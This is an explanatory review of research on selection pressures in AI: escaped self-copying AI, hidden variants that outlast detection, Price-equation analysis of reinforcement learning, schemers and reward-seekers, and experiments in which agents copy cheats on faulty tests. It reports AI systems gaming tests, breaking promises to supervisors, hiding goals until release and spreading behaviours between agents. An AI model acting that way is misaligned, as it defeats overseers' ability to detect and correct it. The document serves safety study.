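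They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Boudry quotes the objection that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which open models spread, so the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". He answers that selection by many people is still breeding. No central programme produced medieval crops or dog breeds, and dogs became more varied because their breeders wanted different things. Someone who selects an AI for hacking or for holding users' attention may do harm, as tobacco companies did with addictive cigarettes, but in his view that harm comes from human intentions and not from blind evolution.

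Diverse breeders are a safeguard only if their incentives differ. If thousands of companies all try to keep users on their platforms longer, their separate decisions will favour similar traits. Boudry also acknowledges that many of the old breeders' decisions were unconscious. Even deliberate acts can select for traits nobody intended, as when ivory poaching led to more tuskless elephants.

### If AI went feral

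A feral population is one that has escaped human control of its reproduction. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such escapes, notes that domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, but many have established themselves there anyway. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without supervision could become selfish and pose a grave danger.

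Boudry thinks self-copying AI will probably escape at some point, by accident or through malice, and that imperfect attempts to destroy it would favour hardier strains. But he doesn't expect a catastrophe. Virus writers have competed with security experts for decades, and some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet malware has not overrun the world's computers. He expects a similar contest with escaped AI, in which well-behaved AI systems help hunt it down.

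Malware is weak evidence that selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones, because most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, as Boudry and Friederich note. New kinds come mainly from human programmers, so we can infer little from malware about software that could adapt on its own.

Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The myxoma virus shows why this is often true, but also why it may offer little comfort. Australian scientists released the virus in 1950 to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, less deadly strains had become more common because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus. Many of these strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Selection for mildness also depends on the parasite's need for a living host. A self-copying program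 would need working computers and electricity, and would need people only as long as people supplied them.

### Testing and precaution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. Suppose that a system fails dangerously in one task out of 100,000. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no failure. If the system then handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

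Boudry again replies that breeders managed without knowing genetics. But a developer who overlooks a rare fault in a model may distribute it in every copy, whereas a fault that a breeder overlooks in a puppy affects one dog.

The reply also points out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. This did not result from evolution, but it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues therefore invoke the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

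Boudry objects that precaution can also harm people. He cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

The Rio Declaration's version of the principle covers only cost-effective measures, so whether it applies depends largely on the particular rule. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without supervision would cost little, because few useful products need that ability. But the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a more demanding recommendation, that control over the reproduction of AI systems should be centralised, "absolute and complete". Many people already have open models on their own computers and can copy them as easily as any other file, so complete control would require governments to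 police ordinary copying. Even then, it might come too late for the models already in circulation.

### Measuring the risk

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they no longer favour deception. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to apply. They want assessors to ask whether each system can "become a lineage".

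Rana and Singh propose assessing AI systems for five properties. Assessors would check whether a system can start new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist, and whether anything modifies them. They would also look for pressures that favour some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success in avoiding detection, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each variant's ancestry, be able to revoke any variant, and have to show before release that they could shut the system down. The proposal would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

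These conditions are clear enough to audit, but they are mostly prohibitions rather than numerical thresholds. The five properties cover many ordinary agents, such as OpenClaw. To distinguish a harmless agent from the start of a dangerous lineage, regulators would also need to know how fast each variant spreads and how often people remove it, which they could learn from ancestry records.

### A simple model

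A model of the kind that Cowen requested can show how the two rates interact. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a large population contains ordinary AI systems and a self-serving variant, and that both pass on their traits exactly. In each cycle of copying, the variant gains 5% more copies than ordinary systems do. People then detect and retire each self-serving system with probability d, and never retire an ordinary one by mistake. The variant's odds are the number of self-serving systems for each ordinary one. In each cycle they change by a factor of

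1.05 × (1 − d).

The variant declines if d exceeds about 4.8%, because this factor is then below 1. If d is 2%, the factor is 1.029, and the variant grows from 1 in 1,000 systems to half the population in about 242 cycles. If d is 10%, the factor is 0.945, and the variant's odds halve about every 12 cycles.

The time this takes depends on what people are copying. 242 cycles take eight months if users copy and replace agent templates daily, but 121 years if a company releases a new generation of its product every six months.

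In this model, if selfishness brings 5% more copies, people can miss nine self-serving systems out of ten in every cycle and still make the variant decline. The required detection rate rises with the variant's advantage. If selfishness brings 20% more copies, d has to exceed about 17%. If people prefer docile systems, as Cowen expected, the advantage may be negative, in which case the variant will decline even if nobody detects it. The advantage and the detection rate may also be linked, because a company that profits from a self-serving system has less reason to look for the problem.

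A declining variant may never disappear if new cases keep arising. Suppose d is 10% and one ordinary system in 10,000 becomes self-serving in each cycle, for example through a careless modification. The variant then settles at about 1 in 550 systems. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage one system can do.

### Why detection may get harder

So far d has been fixed, but some self-serving systems will be harder to detect than others. Suppose that 99% of them are conspicuous and have a 10% chance of being retired each cycle, while the other 1% are well hidden and have a 1% chance. Both kinds still gain 5% more copies than ordinary systems, and each copy is as conspicuous as its original. At the start of the table, one system in 1,000 is self-serving.

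| Cycle | Self-serving share of all systems | Average chance of retirement for a self-serving system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 0.013% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.049% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 53% | 1.0% |

The policy seems to work for about 50 cycles, and the self-serving share falls by 87%. Meanwhile the hidden systems multiply, and by cycle 100 they make up more than 99% of the self-serving ones. By then the average value of d has fallen from 9.9% to 1.1%, because people removed the conspicuous systems while the hidden ones kept copying. The tests are as good as they were at the start, and no system has deliberately tried to evade them.

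Müller and colleagues warn about this effect, but it depends on hidden systems keeping their advantage. A system that escapes notice by behaving well nearly all the time may gain very little from its rare selfish acts. If the variant lost its whole 5% advantage by hiding, even a 1% chance of retirement would make it decline.

Doctors face a similar problem with tuberculosis, and they treat it with several drugs at once because bacteria that resist all of them are much rarer than bacteria that resist one. Developers could combine tests for the same reason, as Hendrycks recommends when he proposes layering imperfect safeguards. If a second test also missed 1% of self-serving systems, independently of the first, both would miss only one in 10,000 of them. A population of a million systems, 1,000 of them self-serving, would probably contain none that both tests would miss to begin with, although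 one could arise later. The second test helps much less if it misses the same systems as the first, which is likely if both tests rely on language models with similar blind spots.

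## What does selection pressure explain about training?

Selection also happens during training, before a company has any AI systems to copy or retire. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average, so a question whose answers all get the same score doesn't change the weights.

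A model gives every possible answer to a question some probability. We can treat these answers as a population, with each answer's probability as its share. Reinforcement learning meets Lewontin's conditions because the answers differ, each keeps the same wording after an update, and its share grows or shrinks depending on how it scores. The unit of selection is the answer, not the model. The selection is artificial because developers decide what earns a high score, although nobody picks the individual answers.

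All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely tends to make similar answers more likely too, including answers to questions that never came up in training. By contrast, one long-legged wolf's success does not make other long-legged wolves more fertile.

Selection also needs variation to act on. The AI company Reflection wanted its first open model, Beam, to decline questions it could not answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model rarely did this at first, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. The team therefore fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which declined to answer. It then started reinforcement learning, with full marks for a correct answer, half marks for declining and none for a wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing scores higher on average than declining only if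 the guess is more likely than not to be right. The team also chose questions on which the model's answers had earned different scores. Before this training, when the model reasoned for longer about test questions it had declined after brief reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly. Afterwards, it answered 12% of such questions wrongly.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. It also applies to how a model's answers change after an update.

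Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i before the update, and let sᵢ be its score for some trait, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait is

T = Σ pᵢsᵢ.

The update multiplies the probability of answer i by a factor wᵢ. The new probabilities must also add up to 1, so

Σ pᵢwᵢ = 1.

In other words, the average multiplier is 1, and some answers can gain only if others lose.

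An answer's trait score may change as well, from sᵢ to sᵢ + Δsᵢ. The new average is then Σ pᵢwᵢ(sᵢ + Δsᵢ). Subtracting the old average gives the change:

ΔT = (Σ pᵢwᵢsᵢ − Σ pᵢsᵢ) + Σ pᵢwᵢΔsᵢ.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average multiplier is 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of w and s. Writing E for an average, we get the Price equation:

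ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E(wΔs).

The first term measures selection and is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. The second measures transmission, or how much the trait changes within the things that carry it.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that one update multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.2. Let w be the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability, and let s be 1 if the answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't. The average of w times s is 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.48. The average of s is 0.4, so the covariance is 0.08, and flattery rises from 40% of answers to 48%. The calculation is the same whatever the reward was for. The grader may have rewarded flattery itself, or only correct arithmetic in a batch where the flattering answers happened to be right more often.

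For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance also equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average multipliers of answers with and without the trait, where p is the share with it. Here the answers without the trait fall from 60% to 52%, a multiplier of about 0.87. The difference between the multipliers is therefore about 0.33, and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.33 again gives 0.08. For the same difference in multipliers, a trait's share changes fastest when half the answers have the trait and hardly at all when it is very rare.

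In the wolf example, one wolf in ten has long legs, and long-legged wolves have a 10% advantage in raising pups. The selection term is then 0.0089, which matches the earlier rise from 10% to 10.9%. If long legs came only from a good diet, the selection term would be the same, but a transmission term of −0.0089 would cancel it. For the wording of answers, the transmission term is zero, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model produced it.

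The Price equation holds for any population whose shares change, whatever the cause. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses it to derive natural selection, Bayesian updating and the main methods of training neural networks. Frank describes its various forms as "simply notational descriptions for change". The equation would hold even if a developer altered the weights at random, so the fact that it applies to AI training is no evidence that training resembles evolution in other ways. It is useful because it directs attention to the covariance, which can be positive for reasons that no developer intended.

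### Trait hitchhiking

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the equation to study traits that spread without being the target of the reward. Geneticists use "hitchhiking" for a similar effect, in which a gene variant spreads because it sits near a useful one on the same chromosome.

The researchers began with a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which set its chance of a reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. They then varied the correlation between the trait and quality. Rewards changed in the same way each time, but the trait spread when good answers tended to have it and declined when bad answers did.

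Next they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times.

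To measure how far the model deferred to hints, the researchers asked it 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They calculated how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when the hint suggested another. A difference of 0 means hints have no effect, and 1 means the model always copies them. The researchers did three runs in each condition.

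| Hints during training | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
| Right 10% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 25% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 of 3 |
| Right 75% of the time | 2 of 3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. A more accurate hint lets a model that can't yet do the arithmetic score better than chance by copying, and the model may learn to copy before it learns the arithmetic. It could learn the arithmetic, since the runs without hints ended with 99% of answers correct. Runs in the same condition ended very differently, so chance probably mattered a good deal, and three runs are too few to say how often each outcome occurs.

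Copying a correct hint earned the reward directly, so it was more of a shortcut than a passenger. The passenger was following wrong hints, which never earned a reward but spread because, for the model, it was much the same behaviour as following correct ones.

Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance by taking answers from one version of the model and calculating how likely the next version was to give them. The estimated change in deference to hints, averaged over the runs in each condition, was within 0.016 of the change they measured directly. The close fit shows that about a thousand answers to each version of the questions were enough to estimate the covariance well. It could not have refuted the Price equation, because the equation is an identity.

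Another experiment tracked 15 traits inside a model. The traits were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features, in this case 32,768. Five were the features most strongly correlated with correct answers, five were correlated with wrong answers, and five had almost no correlation with either. The researchers trained the model on school-level word problems for 20 updates, in three runs. They changed only layers after the one where they measured the features, so each answer's feature scores stayed the same and the transmission term was zero.

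Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Both changes levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. Across individual updates, the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02; a perfect match would give 1 for both. This test didn't require knowing what the features meant, but developers auditing a model for a dangerous trait would have to know which feature represented it. In ordinary training, that representation could shift as the early layers changed.

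### Belyaev's foxes

Soubki and colleagues compare hitchhiking to a Soviet breeding experiment. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails, and shorter, wider snouts.

The comparison supports the modest conclusion that training for one behaviour can change others. Traits change together in breeding because they share genes or stages of development, and in a model because they occur in the same answers or depend on the same weights. The hint experiment found such a link and measured its effect. But a developer can't use the fox breeding results to predict which traits will change in a particular model, or whether the changes will matter.

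In 2019 the biologist Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes in Belyaev's experiment descended from animals on Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes for decades and some already had spotted coats. Selection for tameness may have made such traits more common, but it did not create all of them. This makes the experiment more similar to reinforcement learning, which mostly amplifies behaviour that a model already shows some of the time.

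The long-tailed widowbird, another of Soubki and colleagues' examples, fits less well. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males attracted more mates. Long tails were therefore a direct cause of mating success, not just a trait that accompanied some other advantage.

When Reflection trained Beam, some tasks had a simulated customer who left out information, so the model had to ask for it. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The team added penalties for unneeded follow-up questions and for asking when the model should have answered, and the habit became less common.

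Soubki and colleagues suggest the same remedy: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. Someone must first notice the trait and find a reliable way to score it. Beam's developers at first gave different marks to confident and hesitant answers, but the grader judged confidence by wording, and the model learned to exploit this. A penalty on flattery could similarly leave a model with only the flattery that its grader fails to detect.

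Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The mechanism is plausible, but their arithmetic experiments did not test it.

### Accounting and forecasting

The Price equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast later ones. Soubki and colleagues needed the updated model to calculate an update's multipliers, and a developer can't assume that the next update will have the same ones. If flattering answers started at 40% of all answers and every update multiplied their share by 1.2, they would make up 99.5% after five updates and 119%, which is impossible, after six. The multiplier has to shrink as flattery spreads, and the link between flattery and reward may also change.

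A forecast needs an assumption about how the multipliers change, and the usual assumptions from population genetics may be wrong for training. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers use one correct method, 10% use another, and the other 60% are wrong. If the methods were animals with equal fitness, both would grow by the same factor, and the first would stay three times as common as the second. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the first method grows faster because the model tries it more often and the algorithm therefore reinforces it more often. After one update with a step size of 1, the methods' shares are about 38% and 11%, so the ratio between them has risen from 3 to 3.4. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post about Geodesic Research's work, calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

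The starting point therefore matters, and two versions of a model with the same initial score can respond differently to the same selection pressure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the team rewrote some of the reasoning examples it used before reinforcement learning, to make them shorter and less formulaic. The model's initial score for conversation did not change, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning.

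### Different motives behind the same answers

Some of the traits that worry people most, such as hidden goals, may not show in a model's answers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why selection by behaviour has trouble with them. It treats a motive as a way of predicting what an AI will do, without making claims about how the network stores it. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behaviour, so all motives that produce the best-rewarded behaviour are equally fit.

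A coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests could be a *fitness-seeker*, which aims at the reward itself or at something closely tied to being selected, such as staying in use. It could be a *schemer*, which has some other long-term goal and scores well so that it will be released with enough influence to pursue that goal. Or it could have what Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*, a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the grader in another.

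If all of these agents write the same code, they get the same reward. In the Price equation, the multiplier doesn't depend on the motive, so its covariance with motive is zero. A developer therefore cannot tell from high scores which kind of agent the training has produced. The difference may appear only after release. A schemer would probably seek lasting power, while a fitness-seeker might continue to do whatever its surroundings reward. A mixture's behaviour would depend on what was in it, and could be much the same as in training.

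Training can put the motives that developers intended at a disadvantage. If a faulty test rewards code that breaks the user's instructions, an agent that always follows instructions scores lower than one that doesn't. Developers can fix the test. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means changing the instructions during training to permit what the test rewards, so that following instructions no longer lowers an agent's score.

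When selection favours several motives equally, other influences, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, decide between them. A single general aim may be simpler for a network to represent than many separate habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Schemers are also favoured because a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming. But a schemer has to work out each time that a high score serves its goal. Training may favour agents that skip this step, and a schemer that only ever pursues reward may gradually turn into a reward-seeker. Habits learned from human text also matter, because reinforcement learning has not pushed current models all the way to the best-rewarded behaviour. Many models finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never happened to try them.

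Nobody has measured how much each of these considerations matters, so the model gives a list of possibilities without probabilities. The list still shows that good behaviour in training does not prove an AI has good motives, and that selection alone does not prove it is a schemer.

Developers also test models before release, which adds a second round of selection. In an "honest test", they truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept and expose itself, while an AI that cares more about being released should refuse. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that developers who keep removing the motives they detect may be left with ones that are harder to detect, much as imperfect detection favours hidden variants among deployed systems. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training. But if those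 tests keep revealing problems, a company in a race must release a visibly flawed model, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the order of events in training could undermine their model. An AI that gets caught cheating early on may never try a subtler version, even if the subtler version would have worked. Mallen still considers the model useful in the short to medium term, but he later added that it leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own aims, which he thinks could be the main source of its motives. He also expects that, once AI systems have better memory and communication, they will pick up motives from one another after release, as people pick up many of theirs from culture.

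### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, but *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each occurring without the other. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, which its designers had not intended. This was reward hacking, but the AI had no concept of reward, so it could not have been seeking it. A model may also seek reward without hacking, as when it considers cheating on a programming test, reasons that a grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly.

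*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, asks when training would produce reward-seeking. In its toy model, an AI reasons about how to get a high reward with probability p, and otherwise relies on skills specific to the task. If S is the average reward with such reasoning and L is the average reward without it, the overall average is

R = pS + (1 − p)L.

The pressure towards reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L), which has the same form as the covariance for a yes-or-no trait. When reward-seeking is rare, the pressure is weak even if the advantage S − L is large. At p = 0.001, for the same advantage, it is about 250 times weaker than at p = 0.5. Meanwhile the AI gets better at the task itself, so L may catch up with S before reward-seeking spreads.

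Varied training can change the outcome. Suppose that reward-seeking, or thinking about the grader, helps with every kind of task, while each specific skill helps with only one. Training on a hundred kinds of task then reinforces reward-seeking on all of them, but each specific skill on only one. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins once training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability raises the required number of kinds of task by roughly the same factor.

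The result assumes that reward-seeking helps and carries over between tasks better than other skills do. Arithmetic and careful reading carry over too, and developers want models to learn them. Varied training might therefore make models more competent without making them think more about graders. The post presents its conclusion as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that measure the quantities separately.

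*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework also predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If developers can identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait, they can change that part of the training instead of penalising the trait after it appears.

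### Changing what a model expects from its grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models had learned about graders. They used checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released.

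The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
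|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The gap is more informative than either rate alone because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made any model more honest.

A broader set of 14 coding tests used harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two authorities other than the grader, behaviour changed relatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply more responsive to whatever they had read.

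Højmark and colleagues also compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the reward-hacking version. Training the model to cheat on particular tests therefore seems to have made it more sensitive to graders in general.

The o3 results are consistent with the toy model, but they don't test its claim about variety, because the researchers compared stages of one run without varying the range of tasks. Later checkpoints may also have been better at working out what a grader's preferences implied for the task.

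The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better test would train copies of one open model on the same number of tasks, with a few kinds of task for some copies and hundreds of kinds for others, then compare how strongly each copy responds to documents about its grader.

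## What happens when AI agents compete or copy one another?

AI agents can learn to cheat from one another as well as from training. Developers increasingly run agents in teams whose members read one another's work, and an agent can pick up a habit from a teammate without any change to its weights. Researchers have begun to test this on whole populations of agents. Whether the results count as selection depends on what gets copied and on who or what chooses it.

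### Cheating by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments. The agents solved programming problems in which one visible test demanded a wrong answer. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by stopping to report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

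The study's total of 20,111 agents counts some agents once for each round they worked, so the number of different agents was closer to 12,400. The study used six commercial models, but four-fifths of the 20,111 ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a line in the team instructions saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Adding that line to the instructions for agents working alone led 30 of 68 to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated once it was removed from theirs.

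Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

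Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An agent that sees a teammate's accepted cheat gets both permission to cheat and a working method. Vaid tried to separate the two by changing the label to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but the method must have mattered too, since most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

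In the largest experiment, Vaid used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, and left out the labels. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single problem.

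Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. Only 12 did after one warning that the test was faulty, and 2 did after two warnings. If the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Contagion or selection?

A flu virus can spread through a school without evolving. It evolves if one strain displaces others because it spreads more easily. Cheating spread among Vaid's agents without evolving in this sense. No agent reproduced, and nobody removed the honest ones. Honesty also wasn't a rival strain that agents learned from each other, because most of them were honest by default. Seeing honest work could even lead agents to cheat. Of those who saw six teammates fail the test with honest code, 14% cheated, compared with almost none of those who saw an empty record.

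The spread of a habit among agents doesn't show whether they are copying it or being selected for it. Suppose that one of ten agents cheats. Three others might read its code and copy the trick, or the operator might shut down three honest agents and start three copies of the cheating agent. Either way, four of the ten now cheat. The Price equation separates the two cases. In the first, every agent continues into the next round exactly once, so the covariance between cheating and number of successors is zero, and the whole rise of 0.3 is due to transmission. In the second, the whole rise is due to selection.

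The unit of selection could be the method of solving the problem rather than the agent. Accepted cheats left more copies than honest code, so there was some selection among methods. But inheritance was poor. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so there was no version to pass on and improve. The habit of cheating also weakened between agents. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

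Agents can evolve towards cheating only if the tendency to cheat persists in something that people copy, such as a prompt, a memory file or the next model's training data, and if operators copy cheating agents more often than honest ones. A company that keeps whichever agent passes the most tests already favours cheating agents if some of its tests are faulty.

Contagion and selection call for different remedies. Contagion requires agents to see one another's work, so an operator can slow it by keeping cheats out of the shared record or by posting a warning early. Neither measure would stop selection, which can change a population even if its agents never see one another's work. The operator has to change which agents get copied instead. Rejected cheats still spread in Vaid's experiments, but if operators reliably retired every agent whose cheat they caught, selection would make cheating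 rarer.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined selection among messages, toward a goal that people had set, with contagion from agent to agent. They wanted messages that would persuade an agent to adopt a belief and pass it on, so they had a language model rewrite candidates over several generations, guided by scores for how well each had spread among coding agents. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread.

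### A market that replaces its losers

The population of agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* changed even though no agent saw another's work. Twenty agents, which ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts, answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how they were doing, so they couldn't plan around either.

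One market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged the agent one unit per token written. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent lost about 209 per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. A third group had no money, and the researchers replaced two of its agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

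| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random replacement | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The first two groups were subject to selection. In the third, agents were replaced at random, which shows how much of the change might have happened without selection. Accuracy seems to have risen even in that group, perhaps because the model tended to elaborate on prompts when it reworded them, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. Selection explains the extra accuracy in the first market and both falls in the second, but it doesn't clearly explain why agents in the first market wrote more.

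The second market paid in full for wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed because this model's short answers were usually wrong. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving prompt descended from a single founder. This is trait hitchhiking in a population of agents. The payment rule was unusually lenient. Customers who can check an arithmetic service's answers would leave long before nine in ten were wrong, but many customers can't check what they buy.

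### Cooperation across generations

The best-known earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), tested whether agents would become more generous over time. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives any part of its money to another, who receives double that amount. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game. The experiment ran for ten generations. Each agent started with 10 units, and the average would rise to 30,720 if everyone always gave everything but stay at 10 if nobody gave anything.

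Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, it rose in only three of five runs, those where the first generation gave away at least half of its money on average. In another version, donors could spend money to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's money. Claude's agents hardly ever did this and became even richer, while Gemini's did it in 14% of encounters and became poorer.

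Removing the poorer half of the agents was selection, by a criterion that Vallinder and Hughes chose. But the new agents knew the aim of the game and tried to improve on the survivors' advice, so they were imitating with foresight. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents less so. Generosity might therefore have changed even if the survivors had been chosen at random, which the experiment did not test. The models are also several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

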